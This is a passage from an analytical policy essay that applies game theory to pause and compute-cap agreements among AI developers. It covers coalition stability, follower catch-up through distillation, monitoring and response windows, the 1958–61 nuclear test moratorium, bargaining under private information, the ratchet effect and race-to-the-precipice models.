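| **Let the agreement lapse** | A and B can't find any terms that both would keep | Both fall back to racing |

If the agreement lapses, each developer gets 5 from racing, compared with 8 under the looser cap. A lapse is still better than a pause that one developer has secretly broken, because the other then gets the worst payoff without knowing it. A and B could also combine responses by loosening the cap now and inviting C to join later, although all three would then have to bargain over C's share.

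### Why an outsider may prefer to stay out

Economists who study environmental treaties use a test borrowed from work on cartels. A group is *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) applied two models to treaties that no third party can enforce. He concluded from both that such treaties can do little good, at least when many countries share the resource. He explains that once the others cooperate, a country does even better by leaving the work to them.

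A small example shows how this limits the size of a group. Each developer chooses how much to slow down. A developer that slows by an amount x loses x²/2, and every other developer gains x because the slowdown lowers a risk that they all face. Each member slows by the amount that is best for the group as a whole, which is one less than the number of members. Outsiders don't slow down at all.

| Members | Each slows by | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
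|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Each member of a group of four gets 4.5. If one leaves, the other three each slow by 2, and the one that left gets 6 without giving up anything. A group of four is therefore unstable, and the largest stable group has three members. That limit depends on the particular formulas, and real treaties have attracted far more members. The Paris climate agreement includes nearly every country, though it lets each choose its own target. But the same difficulty arises under other formulas whenever a larger group demands more of its members, because an outsider then gains more without contributing.

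AI developers have an additional reason to stay out. The outsider in this example gains only from lower risk, while C would also win customers from A and B.

### What could persuade C to join

A and B can give members a benefit that outsiders don't get. In the example, a group of four stays together if each member gets an extra benefit of at least 1.5, and a group of five does if each gets at least 4. Penalties on outsiders work the same way. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers.

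For AI, the benefit might be help with protecting model weights, early warnings of attacks or access to shared safety tests. A penalty might be losing access to advanced chips. A government would probably have to impose that penalty, because A and B would be taking a serious antitrust risk if they agreed to cut off a competitor.

C's decision also depends on what it expects A and B to do if it refuses to join. If they will hold back whatever C does, C does best to keep racing, as B did when A promised to pause unconditionally. C has more reason to join if A and B threaten to race otherwise.

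C may not believe this threat once A and B have loosened their cap, because carrying it out would mean giving up an agreement worth 8 to each of them for a race worth 5. The threat is more believable under the old pause, which A and B can't sustain without C anyway. They therefore have a reason to invite C before loosening the terms. If C refuses, A and B could sign a cap for only six months, so they aren't tied for years to terms that assume C will never join.

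A rival may find it easier to make a parallel promise than to sign somebody else's. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a separate set, announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found strong similarities between the two sets, including promises to test models for severe threats and to be open about what those models can do. But the Chinese companies put more emphasis on securing data and infrastructure and less on danger thresholds. Similar commitments could help bring a new developer into a pause, but neither group has agreed to a joint pause.

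C could also sign to get the benefits and then train in secret. *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) points out that economists often call a treaty self-enforcing when they have shown only that its membership is stable, not that its members will comply.

### How quickly a follower catches up

If C stays out, A and B need to know how long they can hold back before C overtakes them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

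Suppose C is 60 points behind on some scale of capability. Its own research adds 2 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap, which is 8 points a month at first. C is moving at 10 points a month, so it looks six months behind. But if A and B stop, diffusion soon slows down. With s for the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u for the initial ratio of diffusion to own research, here 8/2 = 4, the catch-up time is:

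ln(1 + u)/s = ln(5)/0.133 ≈ 12 months

A follower that copies a lot is therefore less threatening than its speed suggests. In Gan's main scenario, which has similar figures, the follower is six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took the six and 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the 81% from them, so none of these figures was measured.

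A and B can also use the model to estimate roughly how far they must loosen a cap. To stay ahead, they only need to match the pace of C's own research, which is 2 points a month in the example, not C's present speed of 10. If they advance at 4 points a month, the gap shrinks from 60 points to 15 and stays there. If they then stopped, C could catch up in about five months instead of 12. A cap that is only just loose enough therefore leaves them little time to react if C has a breakthrough.

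Staying ahead doesn't make anyone safe. Gan calculates that the leader in his scenario could stay ahead by putting under 1% of its computing power into capability research. Even if it also put a quarter into safety, he still finds a 67% chance of catastrophe, nearly all of it from the follower. Some limits on the leader make matters worse than an open race, because they slow it down late and let the follower catch up when models are most dangerous. These probabilities start from an assumed 75% risk for a single country developing at full speed, so they are useful for comparing policies within the scenario but not as forecasts.

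### How much Chinese developers rely on American models

China's leading developers are the most obvious outsiders to an agreement among American companies. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch compares public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the gap.

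IFP, an American think tank, estimates that without copying, the top American developers would lead the Chinese ones by about 13 months, based on past trends and the Americans having about 16 times as much AI computing power. IFP thinks Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following a little higher, because a follower can also buy older training data cheaply and learn from techniques that others have already tested.

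IFP's half and Gan's 81% measure different things. IFP estimates how much of a lead Chinese developers have recovered, while Gan calculates how much of a follower's current speed comes from the leader. Both figures suggest that a follower would slow down if it had nothing new to follow, but they rest on little evidence. IFP relied partly on distillation experiments by DeepSeek, and even a careful estimate from a few experiments may not apply to the next generation of models.

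The effect on the American lead then depends heavily on the type of pause. If American companies keep new models off the market for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and a ChinaTalk article predicts that the gap will stay roughly the same or even widen. If the companies instead limit their own computing power or their use of AI in research, the article predicts that they will lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. But companies can keep building models under any pause on deployment, which is why holding back releases protects their lead.

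They could also try to make copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers trying to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data, although it expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign servers. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code and the model's actions. That September, Anthropic disclosed an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges that targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

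Gan calculates that halving diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps through chip controls, would lengthen it to 13.5. Either restriction would give A and B a little more time, but he doesn't estimate the cost or feasibility of either. Restrictions may also make C less willing to join, unless A and B offer to lift them when it does.

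### Why a pause may have an end date

Once a follower has joined a pause, the leader has to worry that the follower will advance in secret. The *response window* is the time a party has to respond before a rival's secret advance becomes decisive. Gan assumes this happens when the follower catches up with the paused leader, so the window is the follower's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme.

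He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, while the other gets 0.6. If the other does find out, it restarts and both get 1. With p as the chance of detection within the window, cheating doesn't pay when:

2.5 ≥ 1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

This gives p ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, so inspectors can deter a secret advance even if they would miss it two times in three. They have to look more intensively to reach 32% when the window is shorter. Gan measures their effort by m, the average number of times per month they would discover a continuing breach, and finds that m must be at least 0.383 divided by the window in months.

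Neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27 = 0.0556 either, because each unit of m lowers each country's payoff by 27 and pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing. The pause therefore needs a window of at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The window shrinks even if everybody complies, because a pause on research doesn't stop the countries from installing more chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore has the same amount of research to do as one that starts on the first day, but can do it twice as fast.

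| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspection. More precisely, the pause ends at month 18.9. A one-month delay in restarting the leader's programme moves the end to month 14.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause.

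Two changes make the pause last longer. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, pausing together becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the pause lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause lasts through month 31.8. The calculation stops there because Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before then. His reasoning also suggests limiting the number of chips, not just their use, because growth in computing power shortens the window.

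American rivals may have less time than the countries in this scenario. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research catches up in 4.4 months. Such a pair could never start a pause at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost, because they would then need a window of only 3.45 months.

Gan acknowledges that he chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. He considers only two parties, and solves the game for one review at a time without modelling renegotiation. In his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months falls behind for a while but still reaches the most advanced level first, so being overtaken may not be decisive. When he replaces the chosen risks with those from his simulation, a race at the start is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart.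 Its threat to restart isn't believable until month 6.1, and the pause can hold only from then until month 10.4.

For companies, an even larger difficulty is that Gan's analysis covers hidden action but not private information about capabilities. The countries in it know exactly how far apart they are when the pause begins. If A has a much stronger in-house model than B realises, B can't calculate its response window and may pay for far too little monitoring.

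The dates are therefore much less reliable than the direction of the change. A drafter can act on the direction by requiring faster detection as a pause goes on. Inspectors who would discover a secret run within ten months are quick enough on the first day, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, but too slow a year later, when it needs 8.6 months.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

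The nuclear powers once kept a voluntary pause while an entrant ignored it. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put the United States under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. The United States and Britain offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if treaty talks began and the Soviet Union didn't resume testing. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in the first days of November, but the Americans kept to their offer. This chronology comes from *Statement by the Prime Minister* (Menzies, 1961), whose author was Australia's prime minister and strongly hostile to the Soviet side.

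The three powers then went almost three years without testing while they negotiated in Geneva. None of them had made a binding promise. The New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported that in August 1959 the Soviet government said it would not resume testing "if the Western Powers do not resume". In December Eisenhower let the American commitment expire and promised only to announce any new tests beforehand. There was no inspection, and an American options paper published by the Office of the Historian warned that the Soviets might be testing undetected.

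France was the entrant, and in July 1958, before the pause began, it had chosen early 1960 for its first nuclear test, according to a French document held by ICAAD, an advocacy group. According to Papers Past's *French Bomb*, French officials said in August 1959 that the voluntary ban didn't apply to them. France exploded its first device in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961.

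On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests, and it did so two days later. The United States resumed underground tests under Kennedy's order of 5 September, and Britain joined it with great reluctance, according to Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*.

There is some evidence that France caused the collapse. In May 1961 the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, threatened to leave the talks and resume testing if France or another Western power tested again. NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Talks* reports that he accused Britain and the United States of encouraging the French tests and benefiting from the results, and that both countries denied it. If he was right, the Americans were getting some of the benefits of testing without breaking their own promise. Two AI developers would have the same argument if one of them had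 invested in a new developer and could see its research.

The timing makes the French tests look more like a pretext for the Soviet Union to resume testing. Five weeks after the first French test, the Soviet Union said it was willing to sign a treaty banning most tests. Menzies writes that it didn't raise the French tests in Geneva until March 1961, after the third. According to Press' *A-Test by France* (1961), Moscow Radio condemned the fourth test in April, but the Soviet delegate in Geneva didn't mention it. Menzies lists no further French test between Tsarapkin's threat in May and the Soviet announcement in August, so the event that was supposed to justify resuming hadn't happened.

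The Soviet government had other reasons. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, blamed Western threats over Germany, where the two sides were confronting each other over Berlin. The White House (1961) called that crisis a pretext too. American intelligence agencies, in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), thought that Soviet military leaders wanted to test new weapons, most urgently for missile defence, and that the Berlin crisis led the government to act. They judged that it had probably decided to resume testing in late July, after many months of preparing the test sites, and they didn't mention France.

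The agencies were guessing at Soviet motives within days of the event, and they may have missed one way French testing mattered. Time's *Russia* reported that the Soviets seemed to want a test ban partly to keep other countries, especially China, from getting the bomb. If so, each French explosion made the ban look less useful, just as C's arrival reduces the value of A and B's pause from 4 to 3. Weapons and Berlin still explain the date of the Soviet decision much better than France does. The French tests probably made the decision easier to defend, partly because the pledge referred to "the Western Powers" without naming them. AI developers can avoid that ambiguity by stating which outsiders count and how far a party may go in response.

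In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a narrower treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. France refused to join. In a statement held by ICAAD, it complained that the treaty had strengthened the lead of the countries that were already best armed. France and China went on testing in the atmosphere, and the United States secretly monitored the French explosions (National Security Archive, 2013).

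The three original parties nevertheless kept the treaty in force. Like A and B under the looser cap, they could continue to improve their weapons while outsiders caught up, so they had less to gain by breaking the agreement. Atmospheric tests could also be detected from a distance, an advantage that a compute cap would lack. Because of this, Kennedy and Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had been ready to ban those tests in 1961 without inspectors.

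## Bargaining again when each side knows only its own strength

The looser cap that A and B could adopt after C's arrival is worth 3.2 per period to each of them, or 6.4 in total. They could split this total unequally by giving one developer more of the permitted computing power. For simplicity, we assume that moving computing power from B to A raises A's payoff by as much as it lowers B's.

Until now each developer has expected 2 per period from racing. Suppose that A may have a strong model that it hasn't released. A expects 3.5 from racing if it is strong and 2 if it is weak. A knows which it is, but B knows only that there is a 40% chance that A is strong. B still expects 2 from racing, and A knows that. An equal split would give each developer 3.2, so a strong A would turn it down, since it expects 3.5 from racing.

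### A single offer

B offers A a share of the 6.4. If A accepts, the cap takes effect; otherwise both race. Assume that A accepts an offer equal to its fallback and keeps any deal it accepts, although real developers may not. B's two sensible offers are 2, the least a weak A will accept, and 3.5, the least a strong A will accept. An offer in between gives a weak A more than it needs, and a strong A still refuses it.

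| B's offer | If A is weak (60%) | If A is strong (40%) | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | A accepts and B gets 4.4 | A refuses and B gets 2 | 0.6 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.44 |
| **3.5** | A accepts and B gets 2.9 | A accepts and B gets 2.9 | 2.9 |

B therefore offers 2, and the deal fails 40% of the time. When it fails, A and B get 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 between them by racing, 0.9 less per period than they could have shared under a deal. B knowingly takes this risk because the low offer saves it 1.5 whenever A turns out to be weak.

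If p is the probability that A is strong, B prefers the low offer when:

4.4(1−p) + 2p > 2.9

This gives 2.4p < 1.5, so p < 0.625. B will bid low even if it thinks A is slightly more likely to be strong than weak.

C's arrival contributes to the failure. The original pause was worth 8 in total. If A and B had been dividing that, B would have averaged 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 by offering 2, and would have received 4.5 by offering 3.5. B would have offered 3.5, and A would have accepted whether it was strong or weak. With less to share, B has less to lose from a refusal, so it risks the lower offer.

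The example assumes that racing is worth 2 to B regardless of A's strength. Racing would probably be worth less to B against a strong A, which should make B more generous. But its value to B would have to fall from 2 to below 0.65 before B offered 3.5.

It also matters who makes the offer. If A proposes the split, it can ask for 4.4 and leave B with 2, which B always accepts because A knows B's fallback and can match it. When only one developer has a secret, letting that developer make the offer ensures a deal, but the other developer gets no more than its fallback.

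### Why A can't simply say that it is strong

A strong A would like to tell B that it is strong and get a better offer. But a weak A would make the same claim, because it would gain 1.5 if B believed it. B therefore learns nothing from the claim and still offers 2.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses this reasoning to explain why countries fight. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon shows that one exists if the two sides can divide whatever they are disputing and neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. Rational leaders may still fail to find it because each side has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

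In Fearon's bargaining model, one state decides how much to take from another, which either accepts the loss or goes to war. The first state doesn't know how costly the other would find a war. If its own costs of war are low enough, its best choice carries some risk of war, just as B's best offer carries some risk of a race. Fearon then lets the second state announce anything it likes beforehand. As long as the first state doesn't choose the amount at random, the announcement changes neither the amount nor the risk of war.

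On 21 July 1914, for example, shortly before the First World War, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they knew Russia would say this whether or not it meant to fight. Their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

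A claim becomes more believable if making it requires a sacrifice that a weaker party would be unwilling to make. States do this by mobilizing troops, for example, but Fearon warns that such signals can make war more likely. A developer has a similar problem, since the most obvious way to prove that it has a strong model is to release it, which may be what the agreement is meant to prevent. Outside testing might prove this without a release, but A has little reason to agree to a test if B will use the result to offer it no more than its fallback. In the example, a strong A gets 3.5 whether or not B learns the truth, so B would have to promise it a larger share in return for the test.

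Developers may also want to hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon suggests that disagreements like this can persist because a state that reveals its capabilities or plans may lose the advantage they give it. A developer that lets a rival examine its best model runs the same risk if the rival learns to copy it.

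There is less evidence for private information about capabilities than about willingness to fight. If capabilities mattered most, leaders should sometimes infer from a rival's tough bargaining that it is stronger than they thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often revised their opinions of a rival's resolve. He thinks disagreements about relative power may come more from the difficulty of judging a complicated situation. Similarly, B might have all the relevant facts about A's model and still misjudge what it could do.

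### Why a better procedure may not rescue the deal

A mediator or a sequence of sealed bids might help the two sides reach a deal. In the example so far, a mediator's proposal of 4 for A and 2.4 for B would work, because both get more than their fallbacks whether A is strong or weak. The deal failed only because B was trying to get a larger share.

The problem is harder when neither developer knows the other's fallback. Suppose each fallback is equally likely to be any value from 2 to 3.5. A deal is worth making whenever the two fallbacks add up to less than 6.4, which happens 92% of the time. But an equal split gives each developer 3.2, so both will accept it only if neither has a fallback above that, which happens 64% of the time. An uneven split would save some of the failed deals, but nobody knows which developer should get the larger share, and each has a reason to claim it.

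Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can solve this problem completely. They studied a seller and a buyer who each know what an object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. In the example, A is the seller, because it gives up its fallback in return for a share of the cap. The theorem requires that:

- the two parties' valuations are independent of each other, and each can fall anywhere within a continuous range;
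- the ranges overlap, so that trade sometimes benefits both parties and sometimes doesn't;
- both parties are indifferent to risk, and a payment is worth as much to one as to the other;
- each can refuse to take part once it knows its own valuation, and no outsider subsidises them.

Under these conditions, no procedure can simultaneously make honesty each party's best policy, leave neither party expecting to lose by taking part, and produce a trade whenever one would benefit both. The theorem also covers procedures in which the parties bluff. For any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both parties for their true valuations and then play the game for them as they would have played it. If neither party had a reason to bluff differently in the game, neither has a reason to lie to the mediator. This argument, the *revelation principle*, means that adding rounds of negotiation can't get around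 the theorem.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated the minimum loss in one case. If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, then under the best possible procedure the parties trade only when the buyer values the object at least 0.25 more than the seller does. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only about 16% of the possible benefit. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula, an outsider would have to give A and B about 0.38 per period in the example to make every worthwhile deal possible. A government might provide this as cheap computing power.

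Efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's assumptions fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, much as a fixed share of 4 did when A had only two possible strengths. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties with private information can also trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk. A developer that badly fears losing a race, or fears the disaster a race might cause, could accept terms that a company indifferent to risk would refuse. The theorem also assumes that the two sides' valuations are independent, which is doubtful for AI developers because a breakthrough at A probably makes racing less attractive to B.

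### When a refusal leads to a better offer

In practice B would want to try again after a refusal. If only a strong A refuses the first offer, B now knows that A is strong and does best to offer 3.5 in the next period. But a weak A can foresee this and may refuse the first offer too. By racing for one period and then accepting 3.5 in every later period, a weak A would get:

2 + 0.6 × 3.5/0.4 = 7.25

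A weak A accepts immediately only if B offers at least 2.9 per period, because 2.9/0.4 = 7.25. B's best plan is to offer 2.9 first and 3.5 if A refuses, which gives B 7.79 on average. If A had believed the first offer was final, B could have offered 2 and expected 3.44/0.4 = 8.6.

The possibility of a second offer therefore lowers B's payoff by 0.81 but allows a deal that would otherwise fail. Together, A and B get 15.64, up from 15.1 when there is only one offer. They fall short of the maximum of 16 because a strong A still has to race for one period to show that it isn't bluffing. In a close race, that one period could make any later agreement useless.

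Once A has refused 2.9, both believe that A is strong, and both would gain if B offered 3.5 immediately instead of wasting a period. But if B is known to do this, A loses nothing by refusing, so a weak A will refuse too and B again can't tell whether A is weak or strong. Dewatripont (1989), in *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time*, studied this problem in labour contracts. When a firm's actions under a contract reveal its private information, both parties may want to change the contract. If they can't commit not to, the firm will take the future change into account when deciding what to reveal.

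Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, illustrate the mechanism with a firm that buys insurance against low profits. The insurer can see how many people the firm employs but not how profitable it is. The best contract pays the firm more if it employs fewer people than it would like, because cutting staff costs a profitable firm more than an unprofitable one. After one period of low employment, the insurer knows that the firm is doing badly, and both would benefit from dropping the requirement to keep employment low. But a profitable firm that expects this has a reason to cut staff for one period and collect the insurance.

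The insurer can prevent this only by accepting less information. In the contracts that survive renegotiation, profitable firms sometimes behave like unprofitable ones in the first period, which economists call *pooling*. The insurer then can't be sure which type of firm it faces, so it is less willing to loosen the terms. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that renegotiation tends to make private information come out more slowly.

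They also find that rigid terms can be valuable. If the firm can't change its employment level in the second period, it can't undo the requirement that made its first choice informative. AI developers might get a similar benefit from committing computing power to safety work for a full year. In *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation* (Dewatripont and Maskin 1995), the same economists show that parties sometimes do better by limiting what one can monitor about the other. Under a compute cap, for example, a monitor could report whether a developer is within the limit without disclosing how efficiently it uses its chips.

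Dewatripont and Maskin say that if a contract is complete, renegotiation can only hurt the parties, because they could have written any useful change into the contract at the start. Any contract between A and B would be incomplete, so they need renegotiation even though it weakens some of their incentives to be honest.

The problem may also be less severe when capabilities change. In many of these models, a party's private characteristics stay the same, so whatever it reveals today can be used against it for as long as the contract lasts. In *Optimality and Renegotiation in Dynamic Contracting*, Battaglini lets these characteristics change and finds that the best original contract may then be one the parties wouldn't want to renegotiate, even if the change is slow. Learning about a developer's lead helps its rivals less at later reviews if the lead lasts only a few months than if it is permanent.

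### The ratchet effect

Reviews create a different reason to hide information. When B was dividing the gains from a deal, A wanted to look strong to get a larger share. At a review of a compute cap, A may prefer to look weak, because evidence that it can do more with the same chips strengthens the case for a lower cap. This is an example of the *ratchet effect*, in which a party hides good performance because revealing it leads to stricter terms at the next review.

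Suppose A finds a way to train models with less computing power. Using it openly gains A an extra 1 this period, but the other parties will notice and tighten A's terms at the next review, one period later. A's loss from the stricter terms, valued at that review and including all later losses, is 2. With a patience of 0.6, A values that loss today at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. This exceeds the gain of 1, so A hides the discovery and leaves it unused.

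Now suppose the agreement makes the parties wait one review before using the information. A's loss is then two periods away and is worth 0.6² × 2 = 0.72 today. This is less than the 1 that A gains by revealing the discovery, so A reveals it. The other parties learn about it earlier than they otherwise would, but the outdated cap stays in place for one more period.

Patience makes a developer more reliable as a partner but also more secretive. A and B needed a patience of at least 0.5 to sustain their original pause, and with these numbers A hides its discovery whenever its patience is above 0.5. With the delay, A reveals the discovery as long as its patience is below about 0.71, so from 0.5 up to that level it will both keep the pause and be open about its progress.

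A also has to believe that the others will respect the delay. If it thinks they will do so with probability r, it reveals the discovery when:

0.72r + 1.2(1−r) < 1

This gives r > 0.42. The specimen clause for a compute cap wouldn't inspire much confidence, because two-thirds of the parties could lower the limit with 60 days' notice. A drafter could add that no party may rely on a newly disclosed efficiency gain until the second review after its disclosure. The drafter could also tighten the terms immediately but by less. If the stricter terms reduce A's payoff by 1.5 instead of 2, the loss has a present value of 0.9, and A reveals the discovery without delay.

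Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied the ratchet effect between a regulator and a firm that knows more about its own efficiency than the regulator does. They found that the firm hides a great deal in the first period, and that no incentives the regulator offers then can get every type of firm to reveal exactly how efficient it is. Even when the regulator starts out only slightly uncertain about the firm, the best scheme leaves much of that uncertainty unresolved.

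Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, compared a series of short contracts with a long contract that the parties can renegotiate. Short contracts expose a customer to the ratchet effect. If a tenant readily pays a high rent in the first year, the landlord learns that the tenant values the flat and can raise the rent in the second. Under a long contract, the landlord can't raise the rent without the tenant's consent, so the tenant has less to fear from revealing how much the flat is worth to him. But the two can still agree to change the contract, so the tenant may wait for a lower rent, as a weak A waited for a better offer from B.

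This comparison suggests guaranteeing each developer a minimum allowance for several years and letting the parties change it only with that developer's consent. But they may then be unable to lower the cap quickly if a new algorithm makes its current level dangerous.

Having more parties can also help. *Turning the Ratchet*, a 2024 analysis of contracts with several agents, considers a principal who makes one-period contracts and is tempted to change the terms after learning how efficient an agent is. If the principal breaks a promise, the other agents see it and stop revealing information. If everyone is patient enough, the agents either never reveal their private information or reveal it completely, one agent at a time. The best contracts reward agents heavily when they first disclose their efficiency and less later. In a compute agreement, a monitor that used A's disclosure against it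 too early would lose the other developers' cooperation.

That protection depends on the monitor still having more to learn from the others. If only A and B are involved, or if it is the last review before an agreement expires, the monitor could exploit a disclosure without losing much.

### Whether shared information makes a race safer

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing more about one another doesn't always make AI developers safer. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins the race. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

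The winner of a safe race gets 1, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If another team wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A higher μ means that capability matters more compared with cutting corners. For two teams, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
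|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The teams are safest when none knows any team's capability, including its own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When each knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, however capable they both are. If the rival is far behind, the leader can be careful.

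The safest case requires a level of ignorance that isn't realistic for companies that test their own models every day. For them the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, and which of those is safer depends on the circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, an effect their model doesn't include.

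Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model, so the stronger team is no longer certain to win. Its chances depend on *decisiveness* (m), which measures how much a small lead increases a team's chance of winning. If m is 6, a team that gains a lead of 0.1 by cutting safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. If m is 2, the same cut raises it to only 55%.

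They found that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, with fairly high enmity, the ranking reverses at m = 6. When luck matters a lot, two close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so information mainly leads rivals who are far apart to compete less. When a small lead almost guarantees victory, finding out that the race is close makes both sides much more reckless. As in the earlier model, a team that knows its own capability but not its rival's is never safer than one that knows neither.

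Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built its own in response. When the Americans discovered the truth in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four. Better information might have prevented some of that race. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and they hurried to launch a satellite within four months.

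These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and other causes were at work in each. It is also unknown how decisive a race between AI developers would be (m). If being first brings only a few months of extra sales, m is low and sharing information should help. If the first company to automate its own research can leave everyone else behind, m may be high enough that sharing information does harm.

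A separate problem arises when firms can't see what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms advance a technology that makes a shared disaster more likely. When the risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if, and only if, its rivals do. If the firms can't observe one another reliably, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first. Better information about conduct helps here, so A and B may want full reports on whether a rival is training but much less detail about how good its models are.

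### Which effects weaken a renegotiated commitment

Private information about strength does the most damage when the new terms are only slightly better than racing. If the agreement is valuable enough, one way of dividing the benefits will satisfy every developer, however strong it is, and none needs to reveal its strength. Setting the rule for dividing computing power at the start would also reduce the damage. If the old terms stay in force during the talks and both developers would still keep to them, they lose only the proposed improvement if one refuses the new terms.

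The ratchet effect weakens even an agreement everyone has accepted, because each review gives developers another reason to hide what they can do. The cap may then look appropriate when it is already out of date. Delaying or limiting the use of disclosures would help, but it wouldn't help B decide what to offer A in the first place.

In both race models, the developers have no agreement and are already racing, so the models don't show that an agreement will fail if its members know one another's capabilities. The danger arises if A and B exchange detailed test results, discover they are almost level, and then fail to agree. They can limit this danger by settling the terms before they exchange exact results.

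## Getting capability claims that others can check

Even if A and B agree that a stronger developer should get a larger share of a compute cap, they can't apply the rule until B has good evidence of A's strength. B can't rely on A's word, because a weak A would also claim to be strong. A would have to prove its claim, perhaps by letting a tester they both trust run A's unreleased model.

### Why a strong developer may volunteer proof

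Suppose A and B always split the gain from a deal evenly. If A expects *a* from racing and B expects 2, the gain is 6.4 − *a* − 2, and A gets:

*a* + (4.4 − *a*)/2 = 2.2 + *a*/2

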